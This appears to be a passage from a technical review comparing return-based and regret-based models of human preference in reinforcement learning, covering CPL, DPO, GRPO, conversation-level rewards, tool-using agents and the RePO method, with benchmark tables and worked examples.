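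This is a reason to record the policy if the judges' answers depend on how it would have continued. It does not show that the optimal advantage is the wrong model of a person who grades each action separately. Suppose a deterministic policy makes one mistake, on the third step of a clip, that reduces its return by 1. The clip's regret is 1, but its policy-labelled regret is 3, because the mistake is counted at the third step and at both steps before it. The same mistake on the first step would count once. A mistake after the end of the clip would also count, although a person who watched only the clip could not know about it.

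Cho and colleagues also used MetaWorld, with a program as the judge. The table gives the average success rate (%) over their six tasks. "Copying" means imitating only the preferred clips, and "mixed" data combine clips from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time.

| Data | Copying | P-IQL (return model) | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| Similar policies, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
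| Mixed policies, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL has the highest average in every row, although P-IQL beat it in 10 of the 24 individual comparisons. CPL did worse on average than plain copying, and P-IQL beat it in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is more surprising, because Hejna and colleagues had found CPL ahead on most tasks. Cho and colleagues started from the same recorded attempts but estimated regret with a simpler procedure, and they warn that their labels may be noisier. If a change in labelling can reverse the order of two methods, these benchmarks are weak evidence about which preference model is better.

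When the source of the data is unknown, Cho and colleagues treat each clip as if it came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This did little harm when the policies were similar but considerable harm when they were mixed. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts CPL's loss to learning safe behaviour from recorded data, and cites the earlier criticism of the return model as a reason.

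### Two replies to one prompt

To fine-tune a language model, developers typically show a rater two replies to the same prompt. The prompt x is the state and the whole reply y is a single action. Kallus showed that, for each prompt, comparisons of return can't determine a constant c(x) added to the rewards r(x, y) of all its replies.

The regret model fixes it by convention. If the task ends after the reply, the optimal advantage is

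A*(x, y) = r(x, y) − (the reward of the best possible reply to x)

so the best reply to every prompt scores zero. Suppose two replies to one prompt have rewards of 3 and 1, two replies to another have −5 and −7, and the first reply in each pair is the best possible. The advantages are 0 and −2 for both prompts. In each pair the gap is 2, and under either model raters choose the better reply 88% of the time.

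Comparing single replies to the same prompt therefore cannot show which model describes the raters, however many comparisons they make, but comparing replies across prompts could. If raters compared the best reply to the first prompt with the best reply to the second, the first would have the higher return by 8. The return model predicts that they would choose it more than 99.9% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they would choose each reply equally often.

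The unknown number does not affect the usual training method either. Developers train the model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training. With α as the weight on the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp[r(x, y)/α] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

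Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = α log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both replies, so it cancels. This leaves a loss with no reward function in it:

−log logistic(α log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − α log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt form a class that shares the same preferences between responses and the same best policy. DPO learns the one member of the class for which Z(x) = 1. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which the segments are one step long and start in the same state. The return model and the regret model therefore both lead to DPO.

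The table shows four members of one class when α = 1 and the prompt has only two possible replies, which the reference policy gives equally often.

| Convention | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3 | 1 |
| Average reply scores zero | 1 | −1 |
| Best reply scores zero (regret) | 0 | −2 |
| DPO | 0.57 | −1.43 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, takes a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that this division amounts to changing α.

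DPO's convention also explains why models often became less likely to produce the preferred replies as training went on, which had puzzled developers. In the table, DPO's scores average −0.43 under the reference policy. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred replies first, and then the log-probabilities of those replies have to fall on average. The loss can still improve, because it depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies.

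### Token by token

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The next state is certain, because it is just the old text with the new token added, and there is no discounting. They call two reward functions equivalent if

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s)

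for some function Φ of the text so far. This is undiscounted potential shaping, except that the definition does not require Φ to be zero when the reply ends. That condition turns out to be essential. Each text can arise in only one way, so without the condition one could choose Φ to turn any reward function into any other. For example, a bonus of 5 for a rude reply would count as shaping, with Φ = 5 at the end of every rude reply and 0 everywhere else.

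Their Theorem 1 adds the missing condition by setting the value of every finished reply to zero. It shows that DPO can represent every token-level reward function up to shaping, provided that raters compare finished replies to the same prompt. In this setting, comparisons of regret leave the same ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues found for complete trajectories.

The score that DPO gives to a token is

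α log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

where V* takes the penalty into account. This is an optimal advantage. With unlimited data the answers determine how much each token improved or damaged the reply's prospects, but not which tokens earned the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of an online post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A model trained with DPO singled out the altered tokens and scored most of the others about as before, although its training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative observation that needs larger studies.

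### Reading a reward model as an advantage

A chat model's reply affects the rest of the conversation, but many developers train the model to maximise the learned reward of each reply separately, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify under the return model, in which the rewards of successive replies should be summed. They cite ChatGPT and Sparrow, two early chat systems, as examples of this training.

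One proposal is that the function learned from comparisons is an optimal advantage rather than a reward. If raters judge regret, a reply's score already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation, and the reply with the highest score is the best one whatever the discount factor. The developers' programs would then be correct as they stand, and only the name "reward model" would be wrong.

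Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The assistant can answer at once, for a reward of 5, and the conversation ends. It can also ask what the user means, for a reward of −1, and then give a good answer, for a reward of 10, or a careless one, for a reward of 2. Asking and then answering well gives a total of 9, so answering at once has a regret of 4. Raters who judge regret prefer the clarifying question 98% of the time. Raters who judge the return of the single reply prefer the immediate answer 99.8% of the time, because its reward is 5 and the question's is −1. An assistant trained on each reply separately would learn to ask from the regret judgments and to guess from the return judgments.

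The success of chat models is consistent with this reading but does not establish it. Training each reply separately also works under the return model if replies have little effect on later turns. If developers test models by having people judge single replies, a model could score well while handling long conversations badly. Better evidence would come from prompts where the reply that is most useful immediately is not the best one for the whole conversation.

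The argument is also slightly inexact. Knox and colleagues assume that the model always gives the highest-scoring reply, but developers penalise departures from the reference policy. With this penalty, state values under the ordinary optimal advantages are no longer exactly zero and can vary between states, so the discount factor makes some difference. If raters instead judged by the penalised advantages that DPO uses, every state's value would be zero and the argument would hold exactly.

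### Conversations

With the return model, the unknown number for each prompt becomes harmful once a conversation has several turns. Suppose raters always compare two replies to the same conversation so far. In the example, their judgements of return show that answering at once has a reward 6 higher than asking, and that a good second answer has a reward 8 higher than a careless one. Subtracting 10 from the rewards of both second answers changes neither difference, but it lowers the total for asking first from 9 to −1, so answering at once becomes the better choice under the changed rewards.

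This ambiguity is larger than a constant shift because every possible history has its own unknown number. If a developer changed the discount factor from zero to 1, hoping to make the assistant plan ahead, they would be adding up rewards whose levels the data do not determine. Judgements of regret avoid this problem because they already show that asking is the better first move.

Comparisons of whole conversations also settle the question. The conversation with the clarifying question has a total reward of 9 and the other has 5, so the return and regret models both predict that people will prefer the first 98% of the time. This agreement depends on both conversations starting from the same prompt and on the user's answers being predictable.

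### Agents that use tools

Language models increasingly act as agents that browse websites, run programs and edit files over many steps. Rafailov and colleagues suggest training such agents with DPO on complete runs. Their derivation assumes that the next state is certain, which is true of a token added to a text but not of a website's response. In an undiscounted task with chance,

partial return = sum of optimal advantages + V*(start) − V*(end) + luck

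where luck is the gap between what the agent got and what it could expect at each step. Applied to a segment, DPO's sum of log-ratios gives only the first term on the right. If people judge regret, in the form that includes the penalty, this sum is the correct score wherever the segment starts or ends and whatever luck intervenes. If people judge return, the other terms must cancel or vanish, as they do for complete replies to the same prompt.

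When people judge return, luck can lead DPO to train an agent to choose the option that is worse on average. Suppose a coding agent can test a program before installing it, for a total reward of 9, or skip the tests. Skipping gives 10 if the program works, which happens 90% of the time, and −40 if it doesn't, so the average is 5. People who judge return prefer a lucky untested run to a tested one 73% of the time and almost never prefer an unlucky one. They therefore favour untested runs in about 66% of comparisons, and DPO would train the agent to skip the tests. People who judge regret prefer the tested run 98% of the time, so DPO would train the agent to test.

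The fault comes from combining return judgements with DPO. As in the gamble, a learner that fitted a reward to each outcome could still choose to test, provided people made enough errors.

Different starting points cause a similar problem. One agent may earn 8 of a possible 10 on an easy task, while another earns 3 of a possible 3 on a hard one. People who judge return would prefer the first run 99% of the time, and those who judge regret would prefer the second 88% of the time. If developers also cut runs to the same number of steps, a learner that assumes return cannot detect a constant added to every reward.

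*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) is a theoretical study of comparisons between whole trajectories, and it assumes the return model. It points out that adding the same number to the return of every trajectory is undetectable and harmless. Adding a constant to the reward at every step, however, changes the returns of longer trajectories more.

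### Unfinished reasoning

The two models can also differ on a single reply if people judge only part of it. Kim and colleagues argue that someone who reads unfinished reasoning imagines how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They cite psychology research for this but report no new experiment with people. Their training method, RePO, adapts policy-labelled regret to language models by adding a reference policy.

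The researchers trained small models on about 69,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, where one solution in each pair reached the correct answer and the other did not. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 80.5% after RePO and 77.3% after DPO. On MATH, a harder set, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 65.5% after RePO. The paper reports 56.7% for DPO on MATH in the main comparison and 63.7% in a later one, so RePO's lead is about nine points or about two. On Arena-Hard, a test of general replies, KTO beat RePO at both model sizes. KTO is a method inspired by research on how people weigh gains and losses.

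None of this tests how people judge. The mathematics labels came from checking answers, and Kim and colleagues generated the other preference data synthetically, using language models to write the replies.

Kim and colleagues also removed the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the complete ones. Adding these pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7% for the smaller model and left RePO's almost unchanged at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already incorporates a human preference for finished solutions.

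The regret model does not predict this tendency. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and every step so far was optimal, the complete and shortened solutions both have zero regret, so people who judge regret would have no preference. The complete solution has a partial return of 1 and the shortened one has a partial return of 0, so people who judge return would prefer the complete solution 73% of the time. Policy-labelled regret can also favour the complete solution, because the writer might still have made a mistake in the missing part.

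Human judgements of such pairs would therefore help to distinguish the return model from the regret model. Pairs of agent runs with the same decisions but different luck would also help, since people should rate both runs equally if they judge regret. In 2023 Hejna and colleagues knew of no data set of human preferences over several steps of a language model's behaviour. Later work by Cho and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues compares training methods but does not test whether return or regret better describes people's choices between agent runs.
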